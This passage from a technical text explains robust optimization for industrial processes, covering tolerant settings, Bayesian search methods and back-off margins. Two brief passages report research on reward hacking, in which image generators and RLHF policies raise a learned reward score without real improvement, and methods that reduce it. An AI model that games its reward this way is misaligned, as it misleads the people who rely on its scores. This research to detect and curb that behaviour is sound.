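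expected result ≈ f(x) + ½·s²·(sum of the curvatures along each setting)

For a worst-case error of size e, the penalty comes from slope. Near x, the result is approximately f(x) + g·δ, where g is the gradient, the list of slopes along each setting. The most harmful error points directly against the gradient and has the full length e, which gives

worst result ≈ f(x) − e·‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. If the result rises by 3 points per unit of one setting and 4 points per unit of another, the gradient has length 5, and an error of 0.1 can cost about half a point.

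*Distributionally robust optimization* leads to a similar penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) considers all distributions within a certain radius of the data, where the distance between two distributions depends on how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. To first order, the worst expected loss over these distributions is the ordinary loss plus the radius times a kind of average gradient length. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) also derives this result.

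This gradient is taken with respect to the inputs, whereas the similar penalty that Dao and colleagues use depends on the surrogate's weights. For learned policies, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts Lee and Yoon's proof linking flatness in the weights to tolerance of disturbed actions. Flatness guarantees little tolerance if the actions hardly respond to the weights.

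At the top of a smooth peak the gradient is zero, so the slope penalty is the same at A and B, and only curvature again distinguishes them. An error of 0.03 degrees causes a loss of about 4.5 points at A and 0.04 at B. With several settings, the average loss from random errors depends on the sum of the curvatures in all directions, while the worst-case loss depends only on the largest curvature. *Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) bounds the worst case by penalizing higher derivatives as well as the gradient, though the bound overstates the effect of curvature.

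These approximations fail near a cliff. If the efficiency of freeze-drying rises linearly up to the collapse temperature, its gradient is constant below that temperature, so subtracting e·‖g‖ lowers all the scores equally and leaves the optimum at the edge. An optimizer that checks the predictions within a distance e will stop e degrees short of the model's collapse temperature. When surrogate predictions take little compute, calculating the results at shifted settings is safer than relying on derivatives.

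### Averaging also removes narrow model errors

Averaging over setting error also helps by flattening false peaks in the surrogate. An idealized calculation gives the size of this effect, but it is an illustration, not a published result.

Suppose again that the surrogate's error behaves like a Gaussian process with standard deviation 1 and length scale L. The optimizer averages its predictions over normally distributed setting errors with standard deviation s, and so averages the surrogate's error too. The variance of this averaged error equals the average correlation between two points that the setting error picks independently. The distance between two such points has variance 2s², and averaging the correlation over it gives

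variance after averaging = L / √(L² + 2s²)

With s = 0.3 degrees and L = 0.1, the variance falls to 0.23 of its original value and the standard deviation to 0.48. With L = 2, the standard deviation falls by only 1%. False narrow peaks therefore shrink, while a bias that extends over several degrees remains. These reductions multiply across settings, so if five settings all have s = 0.3 and L = 0.1 in their own units, the standard deviation falls to 0.48⁵, or about 2.5% of its original value.

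Averaging also weakens the optimizer's curse because it leaves the optimizer fewer independent errors to choose from. The length scale of the averaged error grows to √(L² + 2s²), or 0.44 degrees, so a 30-degree range that held about 100 nearly independent errors now holds about 23. The largest of 23 errors averages about 1.9 standard deviations, which is about 0.9 points for the averaged error. The expected overestimate was 2.5 points without averaging.

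A plant with precise control benefits much less. At s = 0.01 and L = 0.1, averaging reduces the error's standard deviation by only half a percent. The engineer could average over a larger error than the plant has, but this would also flatten genuine narrow peaks such as A.

Some evidence suggests that the same effect occurs in AI systems that maximize a learned score. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) trained an image generator to maximize the output of a reward model, a network that predicts which images people will like. Such training often leads to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the images don't improve. During training, they measured the reward's sharpness, meaning how far it could fall within a small distance of each image. As sharpness increased, the images scored lower on two other preference models, with correlations of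 −0.80 and −0.67.

They then trained the generator on the lowest reward within that distance, estimated by taking one step against the gradient. This reduced reward hacking. Perturbing the generator's weights in a similar way also reduced it, and the two methods worked best together. The correlations are weaker evidence than the training results, because sharpness and image quality both change during training and may not be directly linked. The preference models are also only substitutes for human judges. Still, the results fit the calculation, since narrow false peaks should shrink most when the objective includes their surroundings.

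### The price of robustness

A common objection to robust settings is that they sacrifice too much. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Bertsimas and Sim addressed this objection for linear optimization. Earlier methods protected a plan against every uncertain quantity taking its worst value at once, which made the plans very conservative. If ten independent errors each leave their normal range one time in twenty, all ten will do so together about once in ten trillion trials. Bertsimas and Sim let the planner choose how many worst-case values the plan must withstand at once, and calculated how likely the resulting plan is to violate its constraints.

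A small amount of robustness can require very little loss in mean performance. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, show that optimizing for the worst nearby distribution is, to first order, the same as maximizing the mean minus a multiple of the variance. At the setting with the highest mean, the mean has zero slope but the variance usually doesn't, so a small step away can clearly reduce the variance while barely lowering the mean, as in Li, Huyse and Padula's proof for aerofoils.

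Gotoh and colleagues tested this on an investment portfolio chosen from ten assets with only 50 months of data. On resampled data, a robust portfolio had 42% less variance than the ordinary one and lost 0.07% of expected utility, a measure of the investor's satisfaction. In a second test, a robust classifier for breast cancer data had 33% less variance and a mean score 1.1% higher than the ordinary one. They prove, though, that such gains in the mean are small at best and not guaranteed. They also warn against setting the amount of robustness by requiring the usual 90%, 95% or 99% confidence that the true distribution is among those considered, because doing so gave very conservative portfolios.

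Their result applies to concave objectives, which have no separate peaks, and to small amounts of robustness. Switching from A to B, by contrast, lowers nominal performance by ten points all at once. The engineer can't gain a little tolerance by moving slightly away from the top of A, because the peak is equally narrow on both sides.

### When good results count against a setting

An objective that penalizes standard deviation penalizes results above the mean as much as results below it. If one operating point always gives 80 and another gives 80 or 100 equally often, the second is never worse. But its mean is 90 and its standard deviation is 10, so it scores 70 on the mean minus two standard deviations, while the first scores 80.

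Royset gives an example in which the choice between two options depends on the criterion. He states it in terms of costs, but the signs are reversed here so that higher results are better. Both options have a mean of 0.33 and the same standard deviation, so those measures don't distinguish them, even though the first can fall to −1 and the second never falls below −0.33. The 20% quantile slightly favours the first (−0.106 against −0.122), but the mean of the worst fifth of results clearly favours the second (−0.230 against −0.404).

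The objection that good results can reduce the score matters little at the top of a smooth peak, where setting errors can only lower the result. It matters more on slopes and wherever the distribution of results is lopsided. Quantiles and tail means avoid the problem because good results don't reduce them, but they are harder to estimate because few results fall in the tail. Out of a thousand simulated results, only 50 are in the worst 5%.

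### Robust and reliable designs in steel rolling

Engineers distinguish robust design from reliability-based design. Robust design optimizes both the mean and the variability of the result, as *Multi-Objective Optimization Under Uncertainty of Part Quality in Fused Filament Fabrication* (2026) explains for plastic 3D printing. Reliability-based design instead requires the process to meet a limit with a stated probability.

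In *A Comparative Analysis of Robust and Reliable Designs*, Ghasemzadeh, Digonta and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in a model of hot rod rolling, which turns steel billets into rods. They chose the rolling temperature, which varied with a standard deviation of 5 °F, and required the rod's yield strength to reach a lower limit. Their robust rule accepts a temperature if the mean strength exceeds the limit by more than the spread, while their reliability rule accepts it if the probability of reaching the limit is above a target. They set the targets so that the two rules would accept the same temperatures if strength were normally distributed.

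With plenty of data and a single formula for yield strength, the distribution was nearly normal. The two rules led to the same temperature in seven of nine experiments and to temperatures 10 °F apart in the other two. Ghasemzadeh and colleagues then pooled three conflicting published strength formulas, which made the distribution strongly lopsided. In 11 of these 18 experiments, the robust rule's temperature missed the reliability target. In one of the 11, with a limit of 200 megapascals and a target of 0.90, the reliability was 0.66, and no temperature satisfied the reliability rule.

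A reliability of 0.66 appears in eight of the 18 experiments, probably because only one of the three formulas predicts strengths below the limit. If the formulas predict 195, 230 and 265 megapascals and the limit is 200, the mean is 230 and the standard deviation is about 28.6. The mean is then 1.05 standard deviations above the limit, so the temperature passes the robust rule. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation would put 85% of results above the limit, but only two of the three predictions are above it.

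If that explanation is right, the number of rods that would fail depends on which formula is correct. Nearly all would fail if it's the lowest one and hardly any if it's one of the others, so the figure doesn't mean that a third would fail. Testing some rods would show which formula to use, but better temperature control wouldn't help.

Ghasemzadeh and colleagues caution against generalizing from this one process. The robust rule also has a practical advantage, because engineers can estimate a mean and a spread from relatively few model evaluations, while checking that reliability is high can take many hundreds.

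### Wrong and missing noise factors

Every score that depends on a noise distribution can lead to the wrong setting if the distribution is wrong. If an engineer assumes s = 0.3 degrees and chooses B, but the plant holds its temperature to within 0.02 degrees, the plant loses 8 points. If the engineer makes the opposite mistake and chooses A when s is 0.3, the plant loses 55 points. Considering a range of distributions protects against such mistakes only if the range includes the true one, and widening the range sacrifices more performance.

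In *AgentAM*, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani (2026) show how much an optimizer's recommendation depends on which errors the engineer includes. They built a language-model agent that recommends laser power and speed for printing metal parts. The agent searches surrogate models fitted to 279 simulations for settings that produce little spatter, the droplets of metal that fly off the melt. At the settings with the least spatter, the melt was often less than 10 micrometres deeper than the minimum needed to fuse with the layer below. A second optimizer therefore required a margin from this limit and from the limits for other defects.

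With random errors of 2% in power and speed, the estimated probability of avoiding these defects rose from 0.94 at the original optimum to 1.00 at the one with margins. When Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani also included the surrogate's errors, these probabilities fell to 0.72 and 0.91. They assumed the 2% figure rather than measuring it, and judged settings by the surrogate's classifications, not by printing parts.

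These tests vary the laser and the predicted shape of the melt, but not the thickness of the powder layer, which is fixed at 137 micrometres. According to the same paper, however, spatter lands on the powder and changes its thickness locally. The default depth margin is 15 micrometres, so a layer 11% thicker would use it up if the melt depth stayed the same.

No criterion can account for a noise factor that nobody has listed, but tolerance of setting error sometimes helps anyway. If wear moves the best temperature at B by 0.3 degrees, the plant loses only 4 points. That tolerance doesn't help if a new feedstock lowers the whole peak by 30 points, however broad the peak is.

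## Finding tolerant settings with few trials or in simulation

Every robust score depends on the optimizer being able to predict the result at any setting. Early in a search, its predictions are poor because the surrogate is fitted to only a handful of trials, and each new trial takes machine time and material. Engineers therefore have to choose the next trial to learn as much as possible about which settings are tolerant, and the setting they test is often not the one they end up recommending.

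### One round of ordinary Bayesian optimization

Leyendecker, Gonzalez Degetau and colleagues describe the loop as production engineers use it in *Bayesian experimental design in production engineering*. The engineer runs a few trials and fits a Gaussian process to the results. An acquisition function then uses the prediction and uncertainty at each setting to score how useful a trial there would be. The engineer runs the trial with the highest score, refits the Gaussian process with the new result included, and repeats. The search ends when the result is good enough or the budget runs out.

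One common acquisition function is the upper confidence bound, which is the prediction plus a multiple of its standard deviation. It is high where the surrogate predicts a good result and also where the surrogate is very uncertain. In this invented example, the bounds lie two standard deviations on either side of the prediction:

| Temperature (degrees) | Lower bound | Prediction | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
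| 178 | 76 | 80 | 84 |
| 179 | 80 | 83 | 86 |
| 180 | 77 | 81 | 85 |
| 181 | 60 | 71 | 82 |
| 182 | 85 | 90 | 95 |
| 183 | 40 | 55 | 70 |

The next trial is at 182 degrees, which has the highest upper bound. The poor predictions for 181 and 183 don't count against it.

Leyendecker and colleagues ran 15,360 simulated experiments on eight test problems, each with and without measurement noise. Performance depended heavily on the acquisition function, the number of starting trials and the kernel, which is the rule for how strongly results at neighbouring settings are related. They left out problems with many adjustable parameters because production processes typically have no more than six. The benchmark covers only controllable parameters, so it doesn't test whether the recommended settings are tolerant.

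To search for tolerant settings, an optimizer needs a new score and a rule for choosing which neighbouring settings to test. The score is the average or worst result over a range of settings, such as the temperatures around 182 degrees. One trial measures the result at only one temperature, so the optimizer has to estimate the score from several trials. Most of the methods below assume that engineers can hold the settings exactly during the search, in a laboratory or a simulator, and that errors appear only later, in use.

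### Searching for the best average

Fröhlich and colleagues' noisy-input entropy search looks for the setting with the highest expected result under a known distribution of setting errors. It relies on the fact that averaging a Gaussian process over setting errors gives another Gaussian process. The optimizer can therefore use ordinary trials to estimate the average result at any setting, and the uncertainty of that estimate, although nobody can measure the average directly.

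The optimizer picks the trial that should reveal the most about the height of the averaged landscape's highest point. To do this, it draws a random landscape that fits the data so far, built from 500 cosine waves. Averaging a wave over normally distributed setting errors leaves its shape unchanged and shrinks it by the factor

exp(−½·w²·s²)

where w is the wave's frequency in radians per degree and s is the standard deviation of the error. If s is 0.1 degrees, a wave that repeats every 2 degrees keeps 95% of its height, while one that repeats every 0.2 degrees keeps less than 1%. The shrunken waves add up to one plausible averaged landscape, and the optimizer finds its maximum. It then calculates how much narrower its prediction at each candidate setting would become if that maximum were the true one, and runs the trial where the prediction would narrow most.

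Fröhlich and colleagues tested the method on five artificial landscapes with one to three settings, 100 times each. It did better than the other methods on all five, and the margin grew with the number of settings. Some of the other methods were also designed for robustness, but in a separate test they stopped exploring too early. On two of the five landscapes, ordinary Bayesian optimization recommended a setting that was far from the robust optimum but had nearly as good an expected result, so ignoring setting error doesn't always do much harm.

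### Searching for the best worst case

*Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues, 2018) presents StableOpt, which instead protects against the most harmful error. The engineer has to specify only the largest possible error, say one degree in the example above.

The algorithm first looks for a temperature whose whole neighbourhood might be good, so it compares the lowest upper bound within one degree of each candidate. That bound is 84 for 179 degrees, 82 for 180 and 181, and 70 for 182, so it selects 179. It then looks for the error that could do the most damage there. The lowest lower bound within one degree of 179 is 76, at 178 degrees, so the engineer runs the trial at 178. A poor result would rule out 179, and a good one would strengthen the case for it where that case is weakest. After the last trial, the algorithm recommends whichever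 of its selected settings has the highest worst-case lower bound within one degree.

Bogunovic and colleagues tested StableOpt on a function of two settings whose highest value is 20.82. An error of up to 0.5 can reduce the result at that point to −22.34, while the worst result at the robust optimum is −4.33. Over 100 repetitions of 100 trials each, StableOpt clearly outperformed the other methods, which ended up recommending settings close to the fragile optimum. One of these methods chose its trials by ordinary search and used StableOpt's rule only for the final recommendation. An engineer who checks for tolerance only after the search may therefore have run the trials in the wrong place.

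They also prove how many trials are enough. For very smooth landscapes, getting twice as close to the best worst case takes roughly four times as many trials, and a further factor grows with the number of settings. No algorithm can do much better. The proof of this limit uses landscapes with narrow valleys that a setting error can push the process into. Finding such a valley takes many trials, and a narrow failure region in a real process is just as hard to find.

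StableOpt can also handle noise factors such as humidity if the engineer can control them during the search. It selects the control settings with the best worst case under optimistic estimates, then tests them under the noise condition with the lowest lower bound. Unlike a crossed array, it tests only the conditions that look most harmful. In a simulated task where a robot had to push an object without knowing which of two targets was correct, StableOpt outperformed the competing methods except in the earliest rounds.

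### Several requirements at once

Suppose a batch of vaccine has to be both dry enough and potent enough, and 90% of batches meet each requirement. If the failures fall on different batches, only 80% meet both. Daulton and colleagues therefore search for combinations of outcome levels that are all reached at once with a stated probability.

Calculating all such combinations directly takes too much computation, so the optimizer reduces the results to one number. It gives each result a random weight, takes the smallest weighted result, and looks for the setting where a low quantile of that number is highest. Different weights lead to different compromises, such as faster drying with a smaller margin of potency. The engineer has to know the distribution of the setting errors.

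Daulton and colleagues contrast this with Taguchi's method, in which experimenters collect the data before analysing sensitivity. Their own search uses predicted sensitivity to help choose the next trial. Earlier methods for optimizing several objectives when settings are subject to error used evolutionary search and often needed tens of thousands of evaluations, far too many for physical trials.

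### Searching from a required level

Before a plant starts running, its engineers may not know how large the errors will be, but they often know what result they need. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2025) starts from that required result. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for accepting an outcome that is good enough.

Their algorithm AdveRS-2 searches for the setting with the largest robustness radius. AdveRS-1 uses another measure, which they call fragility. It is the smallest number k for which

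result ≥ required level − k·(size of the error)

holds for errors of every size. In the example with two peaks and a required level of 80, k is about 335 points per degree at peak A and 35 at peak B. A large robustness radius gives full protection up to a certain error and none beyond it, while a low k gives weaker protection against all errors.

Saday and colleagues prove that AdveRS-2's average shortfall below the required level approaches zero if the errors never exceed the largest available radius. AdveRS-1 doesn't need this assumption, but its guarantee weakens as the errors grow. The researchers also show that no algorithm can avoid this weakening in general.

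They tested both algorithms on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the setting was the insulin dose before a meal and the noise factor was the patient's misjudgement of the meal's carbohydrate, typically by the amount in about two slices of bread. Both algorithms did better than StableOpt when it was given the wrong error size, but StableOpt did best when given the right one. None of the three reduced the shortfall to zero. If engineers have good data on setting errors, they should use it.

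### The 2026 satisficing method

AdveRS-2 assumes that errors occur during the search and that the engineer can see which setting the process actually reached. Kinnunen and colleagues say the second assumption may be unrealistic. It is reasonable when a sensor logs the temperature, but less so when someone measures an ingredient carelessly. Their method, MRSBO (July 2026), also looks for the largest robustness radius, but it assumes that settings are exact during the search and that errors occur only in use.

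The method is built around the level set, the boundary where the result exactly equals the required level. The most tolerant setting is the one inside the boundary that is farthest from it. Nobody knows the real boundary, so the optimizer works with plausible ones:

1. It draws a random landscape that fits the trials so far.
2. It spreads several hundred points over this landscape and moves each one up or down the slope until its value equals the required level. The points now trace the level set.
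3. It takes a few widely separated boundary points, moves them uphill into the acceptable region, and then moves them as far as possible from the nearest boundary points. The best place found is a plausible tolerant setting, and its distance from the boundary is a plausible radius.
4. It repeats this for about 100 landscapes.

All of this happens inside the surrogate and uses no trials. The optimizer then chooses the next trial by information gain:

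gain = entropy of the predicted result − average entropy if the tolerant setting and its radius were known

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If a candidate trial lies within the radius of a plausible tolerant setting, its true result must be at or above the required level, which rules out part of the prediction. Outside the radius, knowing the setting and radius rules out nothing.

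Leaving measurement noise aside, suppose the surrogate's mean prediction for a candidate equals the required level. The condition rules out the lower half of the predicted distribution, and the entropy falls by ln 2, or 0.69. If the mean is two standard deviations above the required level, the condition rules out only about 2% of the distribution, and the entropy falls by 0.08. The most useful trials are therefore at the uncertain edges of the tolerant region rather than in its safe interior.

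Kinnunen and colleagues illustrate this on a landscape with two settings and several peaks. The highest point is at (0.95, 0.95), but the most tolerant acceptable setting is at (0.51, 0.51). Ordinary search found the highest point, and StableOpt chose the widest peak, which doesn't have the largest acceptable region. AdveRS-2 and MRSBO both came close to the most tolerant acceptable setting, but MRSBO needed about a tenth as many trials. Often, none of MRSBO's first 20 trials were near the setting it eventually recommended. Engineers who use MRSBO should therefore finish with a confirmation run, as in parameter design, and include deliberate setting errors in it.

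### How the methods compared

The main comparison used four artificial landscapes and a simulated robot-pushing task. Each method ran from 30 random starts, with up to 20 evaluations per setting. Error was the largest available robustness radius minus the radius at the recommended setting, so zero is perfect. Because the largest available radius differs between tasks, the figures are comparable only within a row.

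| Task and required level | MRSBO | Ordinary search | AdveRS-2 | StableOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin function, low | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Branin function, high | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Robot pushing, low | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Robot pushing, high | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Three other landscapes, low | 0.00 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Three other landscapes, high | 0.00 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.02–0.04 |

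MRSBO found the best radius, to two decimals, in six of the ten cases. AdveRS-2 had the lower average on the Branin function at both levels and on robot pushing at the high level, but these differences are about the size of the standard errors or smaller. AdveRS-2 and StableOpt also had information that a real engineer wouldn't have, because Kinnunen and colleagues set the error size in both to the true largest radius. StableOpt's results are partly due to its different goal, which is to maximize the worst result regardless of the required level.

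Ordinary search is enough when the required level is close to the best achievable result, because all acceptable settings then lie around the highest point. On a landscape with six settings, MRSBO converged quickly when the required level was low enough, but ordinary search was more efficient when the level approached the maximum.

The optimizer can find the right tolerant setting even when the sampled points cover only part of the boundary. On a test landscape with four settings, it succeeded with points that covered less than 80% of the boundary. With ten settings, it succeeded reliably if it used enough points. Because this test used a known landscape, it shows that the geometry is manageable, but not that a few trials are enough to learn a process with ten settings.

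Kinnunen and colleagues do not prove that MRSBO converges, whereas StableOpt and AdveRS-2 have such proofs. They also expect the method to fail on very rough landscapes with many settings, where the boundary is too complicated to trace. None of the tests involved a physical process.

### Cell cultures and chemistry experiments

*A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (June 2026) applies a robust score to a simulated culture of hamster cells that produce a protein drug. Each culture runs for two weeks, with feeds on days 5 and 10. The eight settings are temperature, pH, and the amounts of two nutrients at the start and in each feed. The aim is a high concentration of the product (titer) with a purity above 80%.

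The engineer specifies a standard deviation for the error in each setting, such as 0.1 degrees for temperature, a hundredth of the range searched, and 0.2 for pH, a tenth of the range. The optimizer adds random errors to each candidate recipe, calculates the titer's lower confidence bound at each of the resulting recipes, and averages the bounds to get a robust titer. It then shows an expert candidates that offer different compromises between predicted titer, uncertainty, purity and robust titer, and the expert chooses which to run.

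In the worked example, the search began with ten cultures. The expert then selected five recipes, requiring both the predicted titer and the robust titer to be at least 1,000 milligrams per litre, with a 60% chance of sufficient purity. After six rounds, the expert raised the required chance to 90% and excluded recipes whose titer the surrogate already predicted to within 100 milligrams per litre. Only three candidates remained, so the next batch used three reactors instead of five.

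The robust titer is low where small setting errors reduce the titer, but also where the surrogate has little data, so a low value doesn't show that a recipe is fragile. Over the rounds, the robust titers moved closer to the nominal ones. The search may have found more tolerant recipes, or the surrogate may just have become more certain. The example doesn't show which, because it doesn't compare the final recipes with those of an ordinary search under simulated setting errors.

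The same paper describes ARRTOC, a 2025 method for choosing set points that tolerate errors in the control system. In case studies that included a bioreactor and an evaporator, it increased profit by up to 50% over ordinary optimization and substantially reduced constraint violations.

In 2021, Aldeghi and colleagues published Golem, a simpler tool for chemists. It fits regression trees to past experiments, and each tree divides the range of settings into boxes with one predicted result per box. Golem then calculates the expected result under setting error by weighting each box's prediction by the probability that the actual settings fall in that box. It works with any search method, and chemists can use it to rescore experiments they have already run. Rescoring adds no data, though, so it can't find a tolerant region that the experiments missed.

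### Training a policy in varied simulators

A control policy has too many parameters to tune in a few dozen trials, so engineers usually train it in a simulator. Domain randomization changes the simulator for every training run, for example by drawing a new friction, mass, sensor error or delay. Training then favours policies that do well on average across these versions.

In 2018, OpenAI used the technique to train a robot hand to turn a block to one target position after another. On the real hand, the policy trained with randomization reached a median of 13 targets in a row, compared with zero for a policy trained without it.

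The varied simulators do the same job as the noise array in parameter design, but the two methods differ in how they score results and what they test. With a noise array, the analyst tests a few chosen conditions, often extreme ones, and calculates the spread across them. Domain randomization usually rewards only the average, so a policy can score well even if it fails badly in a few simulators. A noise array also tests the physical product, which is subject to all real physical effects, while a simulator can vary only the effects its developers included. If every version leaves out the stickiness of a valve, training can't prepare the policy for it.

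The largest difference is that a policy can respond to the condition it is in. Suppose a controller has to remove a deviation of 1, and an action of size F removes m·F, where m is the strength of the actuator. If m averages 1 with variance v across the simulators, the single action with the smallest average squared deviation is

F = 1/(1 + v)

F is 0.92 if m is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and 0.75 if m is spread evenly between 0 and 2. With F at 0.75, a quarter of the deviation remains in a plant whose actuator has the nominal strength. Randomizing too widely therefore makes the policy correct too little, just as overestimating the setting error makes a robust optimizer too conservative.

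A policy with memory can do better. After acting with F = 0.75, it calculates m from the remaining deviation, which it then removes with its next action. A furnace temperature chosen by parameter design stays fixed, so it has to suit every noise condition. A policy's success across varied simulators may therefore come from adapting quickly rather than from tolerant operating points. It could then fail if a sensor is slow or the condition changes faster than the policy can detect.

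### Three printers that should have been identical

The choice between one compromise setting and separate adjustment also arises on real machines. In *Noise-Aware Optimization in Nominally Identical Manufacturing and Measuring Systems*, Schenk, Hernández-del-Valle and colleagues (2025) tested three 3D printers of the same model with close serial numbers. They had previously found that results varied by up to 3% on a single printer and up to 11% between printers.

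Schenk and colleagues printed parts at 25 combinations of flow and layer height, three times on each printer, and weighed them. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, is 0 for identical sets of weights and 1 for sets that don't overlap. It was 0.59 for printers 1 and 2, 0.83 for printers 1 and 3, and 0.47 for printers 2 and 3. They treat values above 0.5 as a sign that machines need separate tuning, so the last pair is borderline. They also take strongly negative Bhattacharyya distances as evidence of little overlap, but by their formula the distance falls as overlap grows, so these values don't support their decision.

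Optimizing the printers together left individual printers still missing the target weight, and the surrogate's prediction errors levelled off or rose. Tuning each printer separately quickly brought the deviations from the target weight close to zero.

The main differences between these printers were stable. At the same settings, printer 1 tended to produce the lightest parts and printer 3 the heaviest, so no shared flow setting could suit all three unless it also made them behave alike. An engineer who knows which printer will make a part can correct for that printer. Robust design is for the variation that remains, such as the scatter within one machine. Tuning printers separately requires trials on every machine, and more trials as it wears. With only three printers and two settings, the experiment can't show when that extra work would outweigh the benefit for a large factory.

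### What each search needs

The searches differ in what the engineer has to know and in how much computation they take. Kinnunen and colleagues timed four of them on a task with three settings.

| Method | What the engineer has to specify | Time to choose a trial | Settings in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | Nothing about noise | 0.8 s | 2–6 |
| Noisy-input entropy search | Distribution of setting errors | Not timed | 1–3 |
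| StableOpt | Largest error | 7.8 s | 2–3 |
| AdveRS-2 | Required level | 2.4 s | 2–3 |
| MRSBO | Required level | 2.4 s | 2–6 |

Noisy-input entropy search is the best fit if the errors are known and the plant sells its average output. StableOpt suits a process where a single bad result is unacceptable and the errors have a firm limit. If the errors are unknown but the specification is clear, MRSBO is the natural choice, as long as engineers can hold the settings accurately during the search. The setting with the largest radius can still be too fragile for the plant, so engineers eventually have to compare that radius with the errors they measure.

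In these tests, StableOpt and AdveRS-2 compared every point on a grid with 30 values per setting. The grid has 27,000 points for three settings but 729 million for six, so Kinnunen and colleagues didn't run either method on the larger tasks. MRSBO follows slopes instead of checking a grid.

A few seconds of computation hardly matter when a trial takes days. At 20 trials per setting, a search over the cell culture's eight settings would need 160 two-week cultures, which would take 64 weeks even with five reactors running in parallel. Domain randomization avoids trials on the plant during training, but it can take millions of simulated runs, and the policy's tolerance depends on whether the simulators vary in the ways the plant does.

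## Keeping a margin between the recommended setting and the limits

The methods so far look for broad peaks, but the best setting of a process often lies on a limit, as with the freeze-dryer at its collapse temperature. A distillation column needs more steam to make a purer product, so the cheapest acceptable product only just meets the purity specification. In both cases the objective is still improving when the search reaches the limit, so an optimizer that scores nominal performance stops there. If the objective and the limits are all linear and the allowed region is bounded, at least one optimal setting is at a corner, where several limits meet.

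If a plant's average sits exactly on a limit and the variation around it is symmetric, the plant violates the limit half the time, however precise the control. The engineer therefore has to keep the average some distance inside the limit, a margin called the back-off.

### Back-off in standard deviations

If the temperature varies normally, the chance of exceeding the limit depends only on how many standard deviations separate the average from the limit.

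| Distance from the limit (standard deviations) | Chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 2.33 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.135% |
| 4 | 0.0032% |

The back-off is therefore k·s, where s is the standard deviation and k comes from the table. An engineer who accepts a 1% chance of crossing the limit uses k = 2.33, so a temperature with a standard deviation of 2 degrees needs a back-off of 4.7 degrees.

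In *Sensitivity-based dynamic performance assessment for model predictive control with Gaussian noise*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2022) tried this on a simulated reactor whose optimal operating point lay on the lower limits of both concentration and temperature. They calculated how much each would vary under the controller and raised both limits by three standard deviations (2.5 degrees for the temperature). In the simulation, the concentration fell below its original limit 0.10% of the time and the temperature 0.20% of the time, close to the 0.135% in the table. The quantity being minimized rose by 0.50%, but it was just the concentration plus the temperature in kelvin, so this figure is a poor guide to the effect on real plants.

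### Putting the probability into the optimization

An engineer can calculate the back-off after the search or make it part of the search. A chance constraint requires a limit to hold with a stated probability:

maximize f(x), subject to P(temperature ≤ limit) ≥ 0.99

*Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) traces the idea to a 1959 paper by Charnes and Cooper. If the temperature at setting x is normal with mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x), the constraint becomes

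m(x) + 2.33·s(x) ≤ limit

The optimizer can satisfy this constraint by lowering the mean or by finding a setting where the noise factors cause less scatter. If the back-off is fixed in advance, reducing the scatter does not help satisfy the constraint.

Applying a limit only to the mean doesn't control how often the process breaks it. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) makes this point about learned control policies, which are usually trained to maximize their average result. It proposes training the policy against limits tightened by margins called back-offs. Back-offs that are too large reduce performance unnecessarily, while back-offs that are too small let the policy break the real limits more often than the engineer allowed.

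The chances of breaking different limits can add up, so each limit needs a larger back-off when there are several. To keep the total chance at 1% across five limits, the engineer can allow 0.2% for each, which raises k from 2.33 to 2.88.

Ahmed, del Rio-Chanona and Mercangöz (2023) use a worst-case version in *ARRTOC*, requiring every limit to hold for all setting errors inside an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's half-width along each setting is the largest error they expect in that setting, which they obtain by simulating the controllers that hold the settings. For a linear limit and independent normal errors, an ellipsoid with half-widths of 2.33 standard deviations gives the same back-off as a 1% chance constraint. The two approaches can differ when the limit is curved or the errors aren't normal.

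### Heavy tails, drift and estimated spreads

The factor 2.33 is right only for normal noise. If the engineer knows the mean and the standard deviation but nothing else about the distribution, Cantelli's inequality gives a factor that is always large enough:

k = √((1 − p)/p)

where p is the accepted chance of a violation. For p = 1%, k is 9.95, and the back-off for a standard deviation of 2 degrees grows from 4.7 to 19.9 degrees. Few plants could afford that. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) starts from a back-off of this form and multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1, which it tunes for each limit to recover some of the lost performance.

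Typical heavy-tailed noise is much milder than Cantelli's worst case, but it matters more as the accepted chance of exceeding the limit gets smaller. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a common model of noise with occasional large jumps. Its 1% point is 2.62 standard deviations from the mean, close to the normal distribution's 2.33, but its 0.1% point is at 5.9, compared with 3.1 for the normal. With a margin of four standard deviations, the chance of exceeding the limit is 0.31%, almost a hundred times the normal figure. A back-off that works well for a 1% target may therefore be far too small for a limit that the plant should almost never reach.

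Drift moves the mean, so it reduces the back-off. Suppose a thermometer drifts until it reads 1 degree too low, and the controller makes the reactor 1 degree hotter to compensate. With a standard deviation of 2 degrees and a back-off of 4.7 degrees, the chance of a violation rises from 1% to 3.4%. Operators see nothing unusual, because the readings are the same as before.

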